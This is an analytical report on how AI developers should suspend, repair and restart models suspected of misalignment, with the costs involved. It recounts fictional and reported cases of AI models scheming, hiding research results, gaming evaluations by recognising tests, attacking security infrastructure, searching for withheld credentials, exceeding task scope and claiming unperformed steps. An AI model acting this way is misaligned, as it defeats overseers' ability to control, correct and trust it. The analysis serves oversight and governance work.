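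It is unclear how much of this would happen in practice. In most of these experiments the student trains on little except the teacher's output. A real successor would train on that output mixed with far more data from other sources, which probably weakens the effect. But Tang and colleagues found that when students learned from the teacher's probabilities, a few hundred texts used repeatedly had about 90% of the effect of 20,000. Oskar Hollinsworth of the nonprofit FAR.AI, who reviewed the study for *Nature*, told Live Science that accidents seemed more likely than misuse at the largest AI companies.

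### A worked example from AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025), a detailed fictional forecast with two endings, imagines a developer in this position. By September 2027 the American company OpenBrain has built Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any human. Agent-4 is misaligned and intends to make the next model loyal to itself. OpenBrain's Chinese rival, DeepCent, is two months behind. OpenBrain's researchers strongly suspect that Agent-4 is misaligned but have no proof, and in October a whistleblower leaks their memo to the press.

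In the "slowdown" ending of *AI 2027*, a committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to slow down. OpenBrain keeps Agent-4 running under restrictions at first. It shuts the model down only after investigators learn that Agent-4 has been hiding its best research results to use them on its successor. Agent-3 and other older models then take over the work.

Agent-3, the older model replacing Agent-4, is also misaligned, though it does not work against the company. Agent-4 began as a copy of Agent-3, and OpenBrain is relying on the older model having a milder form of the fault.

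With Agent-3's help and a much larger safety team, OpenBrain builds Safer-1 during October. This model has to reason in plain English, which makes it easier to understand but less capable. It speeds up research on AI algorithms 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4. Safer-1 is still misaligned, because OpenBrain trained it in largely the same environment. The scenario thus assumes that reward signals carry the fault over, much as OpenAI's investigation later suggested they can. The researchers use Safer-1 to try out many training methods, and by January 2028 they have Safer-2, which is aligned. It has a similar design but a new kind of training that rewards the right goals.

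OpenBrain loses its entire lead over DeepCent during the repair. It spends October training a model worse than the one it had in September, and by December the two companies' models are about equally capable. OpenBrain gets ahead again largely because the US president has closed the AI projects of the five trailing American companies and had most of their computing power sold to OpenBrain. Its share of the world's AI computing power rises from 20% to 50%, five times DeepCent's share. By February 2028, OpenBrain's Safer-3 speeds up research 200-fold, compared with 150-fold for DeepCent's model.

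No real developer can count on a government to give it its competitors' chips. Without those chips, OpenBrain would have had a safer model but no lead over a less careful rival. The repair also takes only about three months because AI is doing nearly all the research. If AI only doubled the speed of research instead of multiplying it by 20, a month of Safer-1's work would take ten months. The order of steps still seems sound. OpenBrain stops the suspect model from working on its successor, falls back on an older one, accepts a weaker model that people can understand, and then changes the training that caused the fault.

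Kokotajlo's team does not recommend the scenario's slowdown ending as a plan. It has since published a plan it does support, *AI 2040: Plan A*. As Rodriguez and Cox describe it, the United States and China agree to a verified deal that delays superintelligence until 2040.

### Would a developer stop using the model?

This assumes that the developer suspends the model. Buck Shlegeris, who leads Redwood Research, argued in 2024 that a developer might not do so even after catching its model trying to escape. The evidence could be a single strange log, which colleagues could attribute to a glitch or to the model imitating science fiction, and they could fix just the weakness it had used. The company would have to weigh this uncertain danger against the certain loss of a model that did much of its research, while its competitors kept theirs.

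He later wrote, in Redwood Research's *Handling schemers if shutdown is not an option*, that in desperate circumstances a responsible company might knowingly use a scheming model, one that secretly works against its developers, if this let it greatly reduce the danger from other companies' AI. He argued that a company that finds one of its production models scheming should, at a minimum, say so publicly and stop nearly all use of every model that is at least as capable. Even if the company believes it has fixed the problem in a new model, it should resume only if independent experts with no conflict of interest agree that doing so is the best way to reduce risk. He guessed that companies would not be this responsible.

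The events of 2026 support part of his argument. Quartz (2026) reported that in the July attack, the agents of OpenAI's research model also got into accounts on four outside services. OpenAI switched the model off after the attack, but it had never planned to sell that model, so it lost no customers. It kept selling GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also taken part in the attack.

OpenAI had a reasonable case for keeping Sol. The agents had been running without the safeguards that customers' versions have, and OpenAI concluded from later tests that those safeguards would have prevented the attack. Also, Shlegeris's minimum policy is about models that scheme in normal use, whereas these agents were trying to raise a test score. Even so, OpenAI alone decided which models to keep running. METR and Redwood Research investigated the incident at its request but had no say in which models restarted.

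Other companies have behaved similarly. Axios reported that the UK AI Security Institute had recorded unsanctioned actions, including attempts to create fake online identities and to insert malicious code into an open-source project. Meta also reported that its models had broken out of test environments. Anthropic paused some tests and training but kept its products available.

GPT-6.1 Astra is probably the best evidence against Shlegeris's view, because OpenAI cancelled its planned launch over behaviour much milder than an escape. But a company that cancels a launch can still use the model internally, which worried him most. So far, developers that caught a model misbehaving have responded, usually by pausing some of its uses for a few weeks, making repairs and then carrying on. No developer has yet had to decide whether to switch off a model that does most of its research.

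### Sol, Astra and tests that a model may recognise

A developer that has built a successor needs to know whether the fault is gone. OpenAI's comparison of Sol with Astra is the clearest public attempt to test this. OpenAI used the hardest ExploitGym tasks, the kind on which agents had cheated in July, and placed forbidden targets in the simulated surroundings as bait. Each model was told to develop an exploit, and could either work on its task or attack the security infrastructure around it. OpenAI let its safeguards observe but not intervene. Sol went after the forbidden targets in 56% of the tests. Astra never did, and it was not simply inactive, since it solved some of the tasks legitimately.

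Another test used ordinary office work. Each run began just after an automatic reviewer had rejected an action the model had tried to take. The model passed if it stopped or found a safer alternative, and failed if it retried a similar command or exploited a bad configuration to get round the reviewer. Astra never tried to get round the reviewer.

These are large improvements, but a score of zero is weak evidence if the test had few runs. To be 95% confident that a model's true failure rate is below 1%, a tester needs about 300 runs without a failure, and for 0.1% about 3,000. About 1,200 agents used the message board in July. At a failure rate of 0.1%, roughly one of them would have failed on its own, and one was enough to pass a method on to the others.

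Running more tests doesn't help if the model can tell it is being tested. Suppose a model would go after forbidden targets in a share p of real cases, but recognises a share r of tests and behaves well in those. It then fails p × (1 − r) of the tests, so a result of zero could mean that p is zero or that r is close to one. In the fictional scenario *AI 2027*, Agent-4 passes its tests because they are shorter and simpler than its daily work, which lets it recognise them. In a 2025 post, *Sonnet 4.5's eval gaming seriously undermines alignment evals*, Redwood Research argued that this Anthropic model had already made such tests much less reliable.

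Recognising the test could have made Sol look either better or worse than it was, so a bad result isn't necessarily more informative than a good one. Anthropic thinks some of its models may have done harm in July partly because they believed their surroundings were simulated. If Sol took the bait because it thought nothing was at stake, 56% overstates what it would do to real systems. Either way, the test shows that Astra behaves differently from Sol under these conditions, but not how Astra behaves when it believes the targets are real.

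Limited use on real work provides some of the missing evidence, and OpenAI relied on it for its long-task model before and after the repair. But such use is slow and exposes the company to the fault it is looking for.

It would also help to know why Astra improved. OpenAI credits several lines of work, from changes in pretraining to more careful and consistent grading during RL, and it strengthened Astra's alignment training again after July. Because these changes were made together and Astra is also more capable than Sol, comparing the two models doesn't show which change removed the behaviour, or whether one of them mainly made Astra better at recognising tests. A developer could learn more by training two smaller models that differ only in how it graded them. If only the model trained with the old grading cheats, and both are equally good at recognising tests, the change in grading is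 very likely the cause. The developer would then have evidence for the fix beyond the successor's score.

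## Which activity to stop first and which to restart first

A developer that suspects a fault in its best model has to decide what to stop before it knows how serious the fault is. Suppose a company has a strong new model, N, and an older one, O. Customers pay to use N, the company's researchers use it every day, and RL training on N is still running. The company uses half of its chips to serve customers and half for R&D. Testers then find that N sometimes works around restrictions, and nobody yet knows how often or why.

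### Four orders compared

The table assumes that customers who lose N can switch to O. The risk of theft remains in every case.

| What the company stops | Exposure to misuse | Exposure to misalignment | Revenue | What outsiders learn | Further progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales of N only | Low, apart from staff | High, since N still works on code and research | Falls | That the company has doubts, but little more about N | May speed up |
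| Its own use of N only | Unchanged | Lower inside the company, unchanged in training and in customers' systems | Unchanged | Much about N, perhaps nothing about the suspension | Slows |
| Training only | Unchanged | Unchanged for N as it is, but N stops changing | Unchanged at first | Much about N, nothing about the halt unless the company announces it | Next model comes later, but research continues |
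| Everything, then a restart in stages | Close to none at first | Close to none at first | Falls | That something is seriously wrong | Stops, then recovers step by step |

If the company suspects misalignment, it should probably stop its own use of N first, because N used internally can reach the experiments, code and training data that will shape its successor. A customer's agent running on N can also do harm, but it can't reach the company's training systems and usually runs behind more safeguards. *AI Behind Closed Doors* suggests that companies could run internal systems with fewer safety constraints than the ones they sell, and that companies that don't test these systems systematically are likely to find faults only after something has failed.

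If the concern is misuse, sales should stop first, or at least the sales that give strangers the dangerous capability. Stopping training does little to reduce either danger today, but it is the right first step if the fault is getting worse during the run, as the probing did when OpenAI trained its research model.

Stopping everything is the safest response to a fault that nobody understands, but the most expensive. It makes most sense for a few hours or days, until the company knows which kind of danger it faces. OpenAI did something like this in its research clusters after the Hugging Face attack, but kept its products on sale. Axios observed in August that the leading companies were slowing some releases and giving selected partners access first, but that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping.

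### Where the customers' chips go

Stopping only sales can make the next model arrive sooner, because the chips that served customers become free for research. In the invented company, moving all of these chips to research would double research compute. Tadepalli's formula gives research compute an exponent of 0.45 and labour 0.55, so research would be about 1.37 times as fast (2^0.45). If half of the freed chips have to serve customers who switched to O, research compute rises by only half and research speeds up by about 20%.

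Stopping internal use, by contrast, slows progress. If N makes researchers 1.5 times as productive as O does, going back to O multiplies the speed of progress by (1/1.5)^0.55, or about 0.80. A company that stopped both sales and internal use, and gave half of the customers' chips to research, would progress at about 96% of its former speed (1.20 × 0.80).

These figures depend on whether the company can use the chips. It may not control the ones Amazon or Google use to serve its model, and its researchers need experiments worth running on the rest. Most importantly, it has to keep paying for chips that no longer bring in revenue. A well-funded company could do this for some months. If lost sales eventually forced it to give up half of all its chips, research would have only as much compute as before deployment stopped, and losing more chips would slow research down.

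One rule in the AI Futures Project's pacing proposal would use the same mechanism in reverse. It would require companies to use at least, say, 70% of their computing power to serve outside customers, which leaves less for capability research. A minimum of 100% would amount to a pause, since no chips would be left for training. Even then, companies could produce training data for later use, and their engineers would keep finding cheaper ways to run models.

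### The internal-public gap

A company that keeps using a model its customers can't use creates an internal-public gap, the difference in capability between the models a developer uses itself and those available to the public. Some gap is normal. OpenAI reported spending six months on safety research, risk assessment and further work before it released GPT-4. *The Hidden AI Frontier* (AI Frontiers, 2025) gives the example of an OpenAI model that had reached gold-medal level in a leading mathematics competition but would not be released for months.

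*AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews in which 20 participants gave a clear answer about whether companies would release models capable of AI research. Half expected companies to keep these models internal, and 20% expected a public release. One participant thought a company would keep its largest model internal and sell cheaper ones trained to imitate it.

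The same delay in outsiders' access to new models matters more when progress is faster. *Model access for third-parties*, a forum post, gives rough figures based on the AI Futures Project's model. In June 2028, the best internal model speeds up software research 2.8-fold for insiders, while outsiders using a model three months older get perhaps a 2-fold speedup. By February 2029, the speedups are 84-fold for insiders and 9-fold for outsiders. According to the post, these figures probably overstate the gap somewhat, because outsiders would use the models for work where AI helps less.

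A gap also leaves outsiders with less information. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) argues that companies often improve a released model once its problems become visible, and that internal use removes this pressure. Regulators need information to oversee internal models, but only oversight could compel companies to provide it. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* proposes that developers report the capabilities, uses, safeguards and governance of these models.

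### Claude Mythos Preview

The clearest case so far is Mythos Preview. Anthropic had never released the model to the public, but it ended up in the same position as a company that stops sales and continues everything else.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that the company, worried by early signs of strong abilities during training, held the model back from wide internal use for a 24-hour alignment review. It had not done this before. Staff got an early version on 24 February, and on 7 April Anthropic announced that it would not make the model generally available.

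Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access, and Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits. The terms limited them to cybersecurity work. Anthropic later extended the project to about 150 more organisations, according to its *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

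Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview mainly to prevent misuse, although its safety policy did not require the restriction. The model could find unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers and turn them into working attacks without help. Anthropic's earlier model, Opus 4.6, exploited a set of Firefox flaws only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did so very reliably, though in a test that left out some of the browser's defences. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* examined the public evidence and also found a major advance in writing exploits. The blogger Zvi, in *Claude Mythos*, predicted chaos if anyone with a credit card could use the model.

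Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview extensively, often with more freedom and less checking than they had given earlier models. Technical staff estimated, on average, that it made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI. Anthropic estimated that overall progress less than doubled, because research also needs compute, and that a doubling would take roughly ten times as much productivity uplift. If progress grows as a fixed power of researchers' output, those figures imply that the model made progress about 30% faster than it would have been without AI. Tadepalli's exponent for labour would give slightly more than a doubling, so the size of the effect is quite uncertain.

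Keeping the model from the public did not prevent incidents inside the company. Anthropic observed a few dozen significant ones in internal use, nearly all with earlier versions. When a researcher asked the model to end one evaluation, it ended all similar evaluations that other people were running. Several times it searched a computer's memory for login credentials that Anthropic had withheld from it. It also posted internal technical material on a public website. Small trials with outside partners produced no reports of serious incidents. The trials may have been too small to reveal any, but the contrast is consistent with the view that a misaligned model has the most opportunity to do harm inside its own developer.

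The gap lasted about 15 weeks, until Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June. The public was probably further behind than this suggests, because *Over eight months of progress in two* concluded that Anthropic had made at least half a year's normal progress in two months. The US government's order then reopened the gap for almost three weeks, though it also restricted some internal use.

Anthropic published a full system card, its first for a model that was not generally available. But the card came out six weeks after internal use began, and most researchers could not check it against the model.

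### Early release or late

AI Futures Project's *Beware delaying public deployment* uses Mythos Preview to argue against delaying release while development and internal use continue. It describes a catastrophe in which a misaligned AI takes over after its public release, having got its goals from an earlier model that the company used internally to build it. Stopping the release would be very hard once that AI exists, because it might pass its safety tests, outmanoeuvre people who wanted to hold it back, or escape. Competition would also push the company to release it. To prevent this, a company has to act earlier, when it first lets a model do AI research.

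Delay also makes it harder for society to prepare. People learn what a model can do by using it, and they can adjust to many small improvements more easily than to one large jump after a long wait. Public access lets outside safety researchers work with the best models and makes it harder for a few insiders to gain power from abilities that nobody else has. AI 2040, the plan by Kokotajlo's team, recommends limiting the gap. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* criticises the plan but supports this recommendation.

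The AI Futures Project post tentatively concludes that Anthropic should have released Mythos Preview soon after training it. This seems wrong for the first few months. Anthropic acknowledged in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards strong enough for a general release. The partners also needed time to repair the flaws the model was finding, which already numbered in the thousands when the project began. The post argues that a limited release misses most of the benefits of a public one. That is plausible for public understanding but less so for cybersecurity, because the partners maintain much of the software that needs repair.

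However, such a head start doesn't last. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts open-weight models six to seven months behind closed ones in cyber abilities. Epoch AI also reports that the lag in general capability has averaged about four months since January 2026. In October 2026 it reported that the open-weight model GLM 5.3 had turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, before users received the updates. Withholding a model like Mythos Preview for much longer than six months would therefore give defenders little extra time.

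Release can also speed up the race between developers. Rivals can use a released model for their own research or train on its outputs, and the AI Futures Project considers this plausibly the biggest disadvantage of release. Sales also pay for more chips, though withholding one model may not reduce that income by much. *Against credulous AI hype*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes figures showing that Anthropic's annualised revenue grew from $9 billion to $30 billion in the three months before it announced Mythos Preview, with all of the growth coming from models it was already selling.

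The danger of misuse can justify keeping a model from the public, but it doesn't justify the developer using that model to build the next one in the meantime. Anthropic could have limited Mythos Preview to cyber defence inside and outside the company, which would have given the partners the same head start without speeding up Anthropic's research.

### Releasing a model before using it for research

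For models that can do all or nearly all AI research themselves, the AI Futures Project prefers the reverse order, in which the public gets a model before its developer may use it for AI research. It calls this a negative internal-public gap. It suggests a rule that AI research use only models at least nine months old. This would probably create such a gap, because a company would want to sell a new model while it waited. The public would then see a new ability before that ability sped up research.

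One weakness is that competitors could use the model for AI research from the first day, while its developer could not. The developer could filter out such requests, as Anthropic has begun to do with Fable, but the filters also hinder people who study AI risk. In the comments on *Model access for third-parties*, a METR employee wrote that always working under Fable's safeguards would make it much harder to measure AI research ability. Another commenter reported that Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had no access to Fable without the filters on AI research.

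Stopping internal use would also deprive the developer of evidence. Monitored internal use revealed Mythos Preview's worst behaviour, and the outside trials had found nothing comparable. The AI Futures Project accepts that internal use helps a company judge a model's alignment, but would rather the model made its first mistakes in settings with lower stakes than AI research. A company could get some of the same evidence by letting staff use the model for office work and customer support, with full monitoring and no access to research systems.

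The order works worst for a model that is dangerous to release. Under such a rule, Anthropic would have had to either release Mythos Preview without adequate safeguards or not use it in research. Not using it would have been safer, but a company that believed its rivals were close behind might well have released it. An auditor would also have to decide which internal uses count as AI research, which is a problem for waiting periods too.

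### Restarting in stages

In August 2026 OpenAI gave priority to safety and alignment work, and ran smaller training runs before its largest RL run. It held back some smaller experimental runs even longer than the largest one, so size was not the only criterion.

If safety work restarts first, it tests the new sandboxes, network controls and monitors under real conditions. Engineers can find out which controls interrupt legitimate work and how often the monitors raise false alarms. Safety researchers can also begin studying the fault while other teams wait. But this step gives little evidence of how a model will change during a long RL run.

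Smaller training runs can show whether the tasks still reward cheating and whether the monitors detect it, but they are poor at revealing rare behaviour. During the training of Mythos Preview, the model tried to get round network restrictions in about 0.05% of episodes (single attempts at a task) and succeeded in about 0.01%. If a trial run had the same rates and each episode were independent, there would be about a 61% chance of seeing no attempts in 1,000 episodes. With 10,000 episodes, researchers should expect about five attempts, but there would still be a 37% chance that none succeeded.

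Even a trial with many episodes may be too short to reveal a problem. Unauthorised communication between OpenAI's agents became more common as the run went on, so a trial that ended early could have missed most of it. A less capable model might also lack the skill to carry out an attack that a stronger one would attempt. The largest run therefore needs its own stopping points, where testers examine a checkpoint before training continues.

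Anthropic's 24-hour review of Mythos Preview, done before staff started using the model, missed its most concerning behaviour, which appeared only in later internal use. The team ran about a dozen sets of quick tests in parallel. In one, they replayed a week of real requests from the company's coding agents, and in another, security specialists tried to get the model to steal weights. The review found no coherent misaligned goals, but the model sometimes claimed to have carried out steps it had not.

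Anthropic gave several reasons for this. Its automated tests could not convincingly imitate very long sessions, and the worst behaviours were so rare that finding them would have taken a large number of transcripts. Because the test group was small, the model was also used for fewer kinds of work than it later would be. This problem has no complete solution, because giving more people access both reveals more faults and exposes more systems to those faults. A company can at least widen access gradually and read the transcripts from one group before it admits the next.

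Internal use reveals less about misuse, since few employees try as hard as a criminal would to defeat the safeguards. Specialists can imitate such attacks, but outsiders will probably find methods the specialists missed. Giving a small group access to the riskiest abilities first, as OpenAI planned with Astra's cyber tools, limits the damage from those methods.

A company that suspended a model over misalignment, and has good safeguards against misuse, should let the model back into AI research last. By then the company will have seen the model do long, real tasks for customers and for staff outside research. OpenAI did not wait that long with Astra and restarted the large training run for future versions while Astra was still unreleased.

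## What a suspension costs the developer

A company that halts training keeps its products and customers but still has to pay for the chips it meant to train on. A company that withdraws a product starts losing income the same day. The table shows the main costs and how they change as the pause gets longer.

| Cost | Halt to training | Withdrawal of a product | Effect of a longer pause |
|---|---|---|---|
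| Computing power | Research chips stand idle or do other work | Customers' chips stand idle or do other work | Grows daily |
| Sales | Little at first | Whatever customers don't spend on an older model | Grows daily |
| Contracts | Usually none | Refunds, and minimum payments the company can't collect | Jumps when an outage passes a limit in a contract |
| Engineering | Safer test environments, repaired RL tasks | New filters and tests | Mostly a single expense |
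| Monitoring | Extra computing power for later runs | Extra computing power for later requests | None, since it continues after the restart anyway |
| Research | A later successor | Little or none | Grows, but usually by less than the length of the pause |
| Customers and staff | Some leave if rivals' models pull ahead | Some leave because they need the model now | Small in a short pause, but hard to reverse |
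| Position against rivals | Slips while rivals continue | Slips in sales, perhaps not in research | Grows until rivals slow down too |

### Six weeks without training

Anthropic is the easiest company to use as an example because it published its accounts in October 2026 in an S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the public. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reported that Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on computing power for paying customers in the first half of the year. Its total compute bill for those six months was $8.9 billion, so about $6.5 billion went to research, model development, internal use and free users.

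If Anthropic had stopped all of this other work for six weeks, or 42 of the half-year's 181 days, it would have lost the use of about $1.5 billion of computing power. Stopping only the final training run would have cost much less. Such runs took 9.6% to 22.6% of R&D compute spending at the three developers that Denain and Wu compared, which here comes to $0.14 billion to $0.34 billion.

These figures were out of date by the end of the year. Li Gan (2026) calculates in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* that Anthropic's compute spending doubled about every six months between mid-2025 and mid-2026. If spending kept doubling at that rate, the company was spending about 2.7 times as much in mid-December as it had on average in the first half of the year.

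| What stops for six weeks | At average spending in the first half of 2026 | In December 2026, if spending kept doubling |
|---|---|---|
| The final training run alone | $0.14–0.34 billion | $0.4–0.9 billion |
| All research, internal use and free use | $1.5 billion | $4 billion |

Kahn gives a higher figure, $9.7 billion, for R&D computing and infrastructure in the first half. That is more than the whole compute bill, so it presumably includes other infrastructure. Using it would make every number in the table about 50% larger.

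Almost none of this is extra spending. Anthropic has committed to at least $475 billion of future cloud purchases, and Kahn reports that it owes much of that regardless of how much computing it uses. Even the SpaceX contract, which InterCapital's *Meet the Father of Claude* describes as running until May 2029, requires 90 days' notice to end. If Anthropic gave notice on the first day of a six-week pause, it would pay for the entire pause and then for nearly seven more weeks. The company does lose the work the chips would have done, but it can recover part of that loss by using them for other work.

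The cost also rises faster than the length of the pause, because the company keeps taking delivery of chips it has already ordered. If spending kept doubling every six months, stopping everything except paid service for a year from the end of November 2026 would waste roughly $70 billion of computing power. That is about 18 times as much as a six-week halt would waste, for a pause about nine times as long.

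Anthropic can easily afford a six-week suspension. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reports $131 billion in cash and a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half. OpenAI was less able to afford one in 2025, at least from its own income. According to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, OpenAI's leaked accounts show revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion, close to half of which it paid to Microsoft. At those rates, OpenAI took in $1.5 billion and incurred $3.9 billion in costs every six weeks. Pausing training would not have changed either number much, but withdrawing its products would have eliminated the income and left most of the costs.

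### Idle chips or more customers

A company that leaves its research chips idle gets nothing for the money it spends on them, except perhaps a lower electricity bill in data centres it runs itself. Idling them does help safety in one way, because a company can't secretly train on chips that are switched off. Some idleness is normal even at full speed. In an example by Dean and Larsen, a company running at full speed leaves 7% of its compute idle because of spares, downtime and new racks that aren't in use yet.

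The developer could sell the capacity instead. Dean and Larsen expect a company that slows down to do this. In their example, capability research falls from 66% of compute to 20%, while customers' share rises from 19% to 51%.

Anthropic's revenue in the first half was $16.28 billion, an average of about $6.80 for each dollar it spent on computing for paying customers. At that rate, the $1.5 billion worth of research compute would have brought in about $10 billion in six weeks.

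The real figure would be lower, possibly far lower. If customers are already waiting at current prices, the company can sell the extra capacity without a discount. If it has to cut prices to find buyers, it may gain almost nothing, because the short-run estimates Gan cites imply that a 1% price cut raises language model use by only slightly more than 1%. Hardware built for training may also be badly suited to serving customers, a risk Anthropic raises in its S-1.

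Developers seem to have had more demand than they could serve in 2026. Anthropic told investors that demand for computing power had historically exceeded its supply. In September, OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to ChatGPT Pro, its $200 plan, because heavy use of Astra was straining capacity (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*). OpenAI had restarted its largest RL run about two weeks earlier, so training and customer use were presumably competing for chips.

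The freeze is stronger evidence of demand than of profit, because Pro subscribers pay a flat fee and a heavy user can cost the company more than that. The API, where customers pay for what they use, stayed open, as did the cheaper plans. Still, the freeze suggests that in September OpenAI would have found a use for almost any chips freed by a pause. So for a company short of capacity, the hardware cost of a brief halt to training could be close to zero, or even negative, and the lasting loss would be the research not done during the halt.

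### Engineering and monitoring

OpenAI has described the cost of its August measures without giving figures. It wrote that meeting the new security standards had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research". Building more secure research environments is mostly a one-time expense, and a company that builds them before an incident avoids leaving its chips idle during the work.

Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security work starting in April, according to Nolan. Even at an assumed $1 million per engineer per year, five months of their time would cost about $63 million, less than Anthropic spent on research and other unpaid computing every two days. The products they would otherwise have built are probably worth much more, but nobody outside the company can estimate their value. The move began three months before the July incidents, so not all of it is a cost of the pause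 that followed.

Monitoring lasts longer. OpenAI estimated that it adds roughly 20% overhead to inference, but the overhead varies a lot between workloads. Its effect on research depends on how much of the work is inference, which is a large part of RL but a very small part of pretraining.

If half of a company's research compute is monitored inference, monitoring adds 10% to the compute each piece of research needs, so the same chips do about 9% less research. Tadepalli gives research compute an exponent of 0.45, which means progress slows by about 4%, or 15 days in a year. A year of this monitoring therefore loses the company about as much research as a two-week halt to everything. That seems a small loss if monitoring prevents even one such halt.

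### Lost sales, contracts and people

Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, or about $183 million a day. If it withdrew every product for six weeks and earned nothing, it would lose about $7.7 billion in revenue. A company that withdraws one model loses much less, provided customers accept an older one. When Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 for nearly three weeks in June and July, it could still sell Opus 4.8.

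Part of the loss falls on the companies that host the models. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* describes two arrangements. Anthropic counts all the revenue from sales through partners' clouds as its own, but pays for the computing capacity and gives the partner a share of the revenue. Before 2026, OpenAI counted only its 20% share of such revenue and did not pay for the capacity. If sales stop, the developer may be left paying for unused chips under the first arrangement, and the cloud company under the second.

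Withdrawing a deployed model can break contracts with customers, but halting training rarely does, because customers have paid to use an existing model. At the end of June, Anthropic had about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to earn. Much of it presumably came from the multi-year deals with fixed minimum payments that Anthropic has been encouraging large customers to sign. If it could not supply a model those customers would accept, some of that money would be at risk.

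But $10.8 billion is only about two months of revenue at the third-quarter rate, and most customers have made no commitment. About 80% of Anthropic's first-half revenue came from businesses that pay for what they use, and many of them can reduce their use or leave with little or no notice. This makes contract disputes less likely, but it also makes customers more likely to leave quietly.

Anthropic's third quarter suggests that customers may leave over a delayed model sooner than PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026) implies. PitchBook argues that a lead on benchmarks loses half its value in six to 12 months, but that customers who have built Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, into their systems don't switch so easily. Williams (2026), in *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong*, gives revenue of $4.7 billion, $11.6 billion and $16.8 billion for the first three quarters, so quarterly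 growth fell from about 147% to 45%. Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown largely to a period when Anthropic's models were less good in practice than its rivals', though he also mentions complaints about data retention and a possible seasonal dip.

Each percentage point of quarterly growth was worth about $116 million in revenue to Anthropic in the third quarter. If delaying a model reduced that growth by 13 points, the lost revenue in that quarter would match the $1.5 billion of computing power in the six-week example. Nobody has measured how much a six-week pause would reduce growth. A company that is clearly ahead might lose no growth, while one that has just fallen behind might lose a lot, so the cost of a pause depends on when it happens.

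Anthropic told investors that it must expand revenue rapidly to meet its computing commitments. Mowshowitz also reads its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) as committing the company to "closing the loop", meaning using AI to build better AI, and as warning that it will lose to rivals if it fails. On that reading, suspending internal use threatens the business plan more directly than a short halt to sales. Anthropic's directors have some legal freedom to accept the loss from a suspension. The filing explains that Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against its public purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects.

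Staff may leave a company that slows down, especially researchers who want chips for their experiments. But the resignations that Siddiqui described in September came with warnings that the companies were moving too fast. More than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had also signed a letter asking for a way to slow frontier AI if necessary. Signing a letter is much easier than giving up a year's research, but a well-explained pause would probably help a company keep some staff, even if it lost others.

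### Six weeks on a capability index

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one scale. In September 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, six weeks of progress is about 1.6 points (14 × 42/365). Open-weight models lag closed models by about four months on average, or about 4.7 points, so six weeks is roughly a third of that lag.

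A six-week suspension usually delays progress by less than the six weeks this conversion assumes, because researchers continue to improve their methods. If Anthropic's November delay sets back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, as Lifland estimated, it is equivalent to about 0.1 points. If it sets back research by two weeks, it is equivalent to about 0.5 points.

The estimate also assumes that the index rises at a steady rate. At the doubled pace that METR found at Anthropic, six lost weeks would amount to 3.2 points instead of 1.6.

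Customers would see a different shortfall, because a company's best score rises in jumps when it releases a model. Suppose a company releases a model every three months, each scoring 3.5 points higher than the last. If one release is six weeks late, the company is 3.5 points behind schedule for those six weeks and then catches up. Its average shortfall over the quarter is still about 1.6 points, but a customer choosing a supplier in the fifth week of the delay sees the full 3.5. The index doesn't measure whether those points matter for the customer's work or bring a dangerous ability closer.

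### Gan's model of who should give up the chips

A company can use its research chips for safety research instead of leaving them idle or selling them. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, asks whether extra chips for safety should come from capability research or from customers. In his model, a single developer working at full speed takes 18 months to go from an AI that fully automates software engineering to one that beats top experts at virtually every mental task. The developer gives 50% of its compute to capability research, 5% to safety and 45% to customers, and there is a 75% chance that humans permanently lose control of AI along the way.

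Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from an example by the AI Futures Project and chose the shares himself, so none of these numbers is a measurement.

Compute doubles every six months in the model, and the speed of research rises with the square root of the compute it uses. Halving the research share therefore delays the final AI by only 4.1 months. The danger in any month is

(h + k × speed) × e^(−S)

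where h is the danger of operating a model of a given capability for a month, k is the danger of each step to a stronger one, and S is the stock of safety knowledge. Adding about 0.69 to S halves the danger. Slowing down doesn't change the total danger from the steps, but it means more months of operating each model, so it helps only if safety knowledge grows fast enough in the meantime.

Gan assumes that half of safety learning continues without dedicated compute, for example from studying models in use. The other half grows with the square root of the share of compute given to safety, so doubling that share from 5% to 10% speeds up learning by only about a fifth. A regulator then looks for the safest division of compute in which customers lose at most 11.5% of the value of the services they would have received over the 18 months, or about two months' worth, and no level of capability arrives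 more than a year late.

Taking chips from customers reduces their service now but doesn't delay new models. Taking chips from research instead gives safety knowledge more time to build up before each dangerous step, so in the case Gan examines, a chip taken from research reduces the danger by 25% more than one taken from customers. But it also delays the end of capability research, when the chips used for that research become available to customers.

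The answer therefore depends on how much of the total compute customers could use after that day, and Gan's break-even point is 63.5%. Customers should give up chips now if they could use 95% afterwards, because finishing early would be worth a lot to them. If they could use no more than their original 45%, finishing early would be worth little, and capability research should give up chips too.

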